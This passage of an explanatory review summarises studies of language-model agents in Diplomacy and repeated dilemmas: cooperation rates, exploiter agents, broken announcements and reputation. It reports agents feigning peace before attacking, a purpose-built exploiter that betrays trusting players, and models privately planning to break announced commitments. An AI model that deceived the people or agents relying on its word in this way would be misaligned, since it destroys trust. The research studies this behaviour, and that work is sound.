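Mukobi and colleagues tested six language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. In each ten-year game, copies of one model played all seven powers. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 achieved higher welfare than players that moved at random, but many of the others did not.

The GPT-4 agents took neutral centers, disbanded their units and didn't rearm. In the five games the researchers read closely, the agents never considered an attack in their private reasoning. In ordinary Diplomacy, GPT-4 players captured centers from each other much more often. In one of those games, England decided to "play along with Germany for now" while preparing a possible attack. In another, Austria assured Russia that it was leaving Galicia as a demilitarized zone, but used the province to attack Russia and sent in a second army.

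This comparison is the best evidence that different payoffs make Diplomacy agents less treacherous, although it measures captured centers rather than broken promises. It also doesn't show that the agents worked out that peace would benefit them, since they may have picked up a peaceful tone from rules about the welfare of citizens.

To find out whether the peace would survive a cheat, the researchers built an exploiter that plays in three stages:

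1. It plays as an ordinary GPT-4 agent until the other players have ten units or fewer between them, or three years have passed.
2. It then takes its orders from one of DeepMind's no-press networks and captures centers.
3. Once it has more than ten centers, or two years are left, it goes back to playing as GPT-4 and disbands its units to collect points.

Like the Learned Deviator, the exploiter keeps the peace until its victims can do little about a breach. A single exploiter profited at the others' expense. The size of its advantage is uncertain because the researchers played only one game for each of five countries and used the largest gain as their measure. The largest gain probably overstates what this exploiter would usually achieve, though a better exploiter might gain more.

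The victims did little to resist. In one game, Germany took an English home center and built three new units. England, which had no units left, was still pleased that all the powers were "upholding non-aggression pacts". France sent Germany a friendly message and kept its only unit where it was. Austria wrote that Germany's aggression was worrying, then disbanded its last unit.

Exploiters also do badly against each other. When all seven players were exploiters, they achieved less welfare than seven ordinary GPT-4 agents.

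All these models date from 2023, and later studies have not settled whether newer ones defend themselves better. In *DSGBench*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reused the prompts with GPT-4o and other models, but combined the scores with results from other games. They observed that agents often lost track of past dealings, which a more adaptive opponent could exploit. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026), Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae had seven copies of Gemma 4 play four-year games. The agents achieved higher welfare when they could talk than when they were silent or exchanged random messages. But the study didn't include an exploiter, and nobody seems to have published a test of a current model against one.

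### Varying the chance of another round

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested whether language models playing the Prisoner's Dilemma respond to the prospect of more rounds with the same opponent. They ran tournaments between the models and ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and the models knew that chance. Successful strategies received more places in the next phase.

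If both players cooperated, they got 3 points each, and if both cheated, they got 1 each. If only one cheated, the cheater got 5 and the other got 0. With these payoffs, as in the earlier example, cooperation can last if the chance of another round is above one half. This condition is met when a match has a 10 or 25 percent chance of ending after each round, but not when it has a 75 percent chance. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

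| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | not tested | not tested | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Both Gemini models cooperated less when matches were likely to end sooner, and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped once cooperation was no longer advantageous. GPT-4o mini did the opposite. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75 percent chance that the match would end but chose to cooperate anyway to build trust. It died out by the third phase of that tournament, while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16.

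The prospect of many more rounds deters cheating only if victims retaliate, and the models also differed in how often they did. In the tournament with a 10 percent chance of ending, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated only 3.4 percent of the time in the round after an opponent cheated it, and GPT-4o mini 15.5 percent. Claude 3 Haiku, which played in a separate tournament, retaliated much less often, cooperating 62.6 percent of the time.

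These were small models even in 2025, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. The cooperation rates also depend on the opponents, which changed from phase to phase. The players sent no messages, so the results are about cooperation, not keeping promises.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four simple dilemmas. On their scale, 0 percent is the payoff when everybody cheats and 100 percent is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The models averaged 7 percent in single rounds and 59 percent when they played the same partner repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round. Changing that chance to 70 or 90 percent made little difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This fits the theory, because both chances are above the threshold, which is again one half with these payoffs.

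Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best. The figure for repeated play rose to 99 percent, while the figure for single rounds fell to 2 percent. The repeated-play result is encouraging, given the worry that cooperation among DeepMind's agents would erode as they learned. But the simulated users could choose only among six existing models, none of which was searching for new ways to cheat.

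### Ten rounds of announcements

The ten-round games in *When Agents Lie* come closer to testing promise-keeping, because each agent wrote a private plan and announced an action before choosing one. Shi and colleagues had the agents announce one after another, and counted a broken announcement as planned if the agent's private plan already included the action it later took.

The share of planned deviations depended heavily on the game. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. GPT-5.2 had planned nearly all its deviations in this game. It had planned only 4.5 percent in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where at least one player has to give up a small reward to prevent a large loss for the others. There it usually decided to deviate after hearing the announcements, much as Cicero can drop a sincere promise after a new message.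 The planning prompt may have encouraged lies, since it required separate answers for what the agent would do and what it would say.

The next table compares the first and last rounds in groups where every player is the same model. In the Diner's Dilemma, each player gets 2.00 if everyone orders the expensive dish and 3.00 if everyone orders the cheap one. In the public goods game, each player gets 5.00 if nobody contributes to the shared pot and 7.50 if everyone contributes everything.

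| Game and model | Announcements broken, round 1 | Announcements broken, round 10 | Average payoff, round 1 | Average payoff, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 90% | 92% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Diner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 21% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Diner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick | 96% | 98% | 2.96 | 3.00 |
| Public goods, GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 5.12 | 5.03 |
| Public goods, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 5.00 | 6.07 |
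| Public goods, Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 90% | 5.99 | 5.21 |

Claude became much more honest in the Diner's Dilemma, but not more cooperative. It kept ordering the expensive dish but began to announce it. GPT-5.2 did much the same in the public goods game, where it eventually announced truthfully that it would contribute almost nothing. Only Claude in the public goods game became both more honest and more cooperative, and by the last round it was contributing about 2 of its 5 tokens. A Diplomacy agent could likewise improve its record of keeping promises by promising less.

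In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents broke almost every announcement by saying they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. This made everybody better off, and their groups earned nearly the maximum.

Agents kept their word more often when it was in their interest. In a game called Weakest Link, the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, so nobody gains by doing less than the others. Claude never broke an announcement in this game. GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements fell from 57 to 11 percent over the ten rounds, and Llama's fell from 72 to 10 percent.

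Every game lasted ten rounds, so the experiment can't show whether longer games would have made the agents more honest. It also doesn't test how agents behave when they know which round is the last, because the prompts printed in the paper don't tell them how many rounds there will be. The agents didn't break more announcements in the tenth round than in earlier ones.

### When models disagree about what an announcement means

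Shi and colleagues also put different models in the same group. When one Llama agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four GPT-5.2 agents, it averaged 0.82 points and they averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, and the others then ordered the expensive one. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing the others. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, each earned 2.00 because both always ordered the expensive dish.

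The researchers attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments while the other two treat them as nonbinding. That fits these results, but two Llama agents in a group with three GPT-5.2 agents outscored them, 4.38 points to 1.53. Llama also routinely broke its own announcements. It may have been responding to the particular mix of messages rather than treating announcements as binding in general.

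A similar mismatch could do more damage in Diplomacy than in the dilemma, where every agent gets another round with the same options. If Austria's model treats an offer of peace as a commitment and Italy's treats it as the start of a negotiation, Austria may leave Vienna empty before it finds out.

### Carrying a name from game to game

If players kept their names between games, a betrayal on the last turn could still have consequences. Winning at once or eliminating Austria wouldn't protect Italy from them, because Austria could warn its next opponents about Italy.

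Suppose a last-turn betrayal raises Italy's chance of winning by 0.30. Suppose too that a bad name lowers its chance by 0.02 in every later game where the other players have heard about it. Italy then gains from the betrayal only if it expects fewer than 15 such games. If the news reaches the players in just one game out of three, Italy would have to expect 45 more games before honesty paid. (These numbers are invented.)

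Reputation therefore works only if players keep the same identity, because a player who can return under a new name leaves the bad record behind. A developer can also replace the model behind an AI agent's name, and the record would then describe the old model.

Players also need a shared record of promises, which private negotiations don't provide. A promise tracker like Duffy and colleagues' could supply one, but it makes too many mistakes to be a fair basis for shunning anyone. DeepMind's formal contracts would give an exact record, although a simple percentage of contracts kept would still make the Learned Deviator look trustworthy.

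If the record depends on players' own reports, it is reliable only if they report honestly. Austria may falsely accuse Italy to weaken a future rival, or keep quiet about a real betrayal so the next victim is unprepared. A platform could avoid this by publishing all messages after each game, but players might then negotiate less openly.

No published experiment seems to have let agents carry reputations from one game of Diplomacy to the next. The closest design is in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), in which GPT-5.1 agents play repeated games of Avalon, where some players secretly belong to an evil team. After each game, the agents learn everyone's role and write notes about the other players, which they keep for the next game. But a player on the evil team has to deceive, so a reputation for lying in Avalon may partly reflect the roles a player was dealt.

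Tewolde and colleagues tested reputation more directly, though again in simple dilemmas. Players changed partners every round. The program gave each player an accurate record of its new partner's recent actions, so identities were stable and nobody could lie about the past. The models reached only 32 percent of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 59 percent when they kept the same partner. When the record also showed whom the partner had played and how those players had behaved, the models reached 23 percent.

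In theory, the longer record should help because, unlike a short one, it can show whether a player who cheated was punishing another cheat. But the models may have struggled with the extra information. They also gave little credit for good behaviour, and cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history.

Contracts might make a record easier to read in Diplomacy. Sanctioning Agents punish without breaking contracts, so a list of broken contracts would include the original betrayal but not the punishment.
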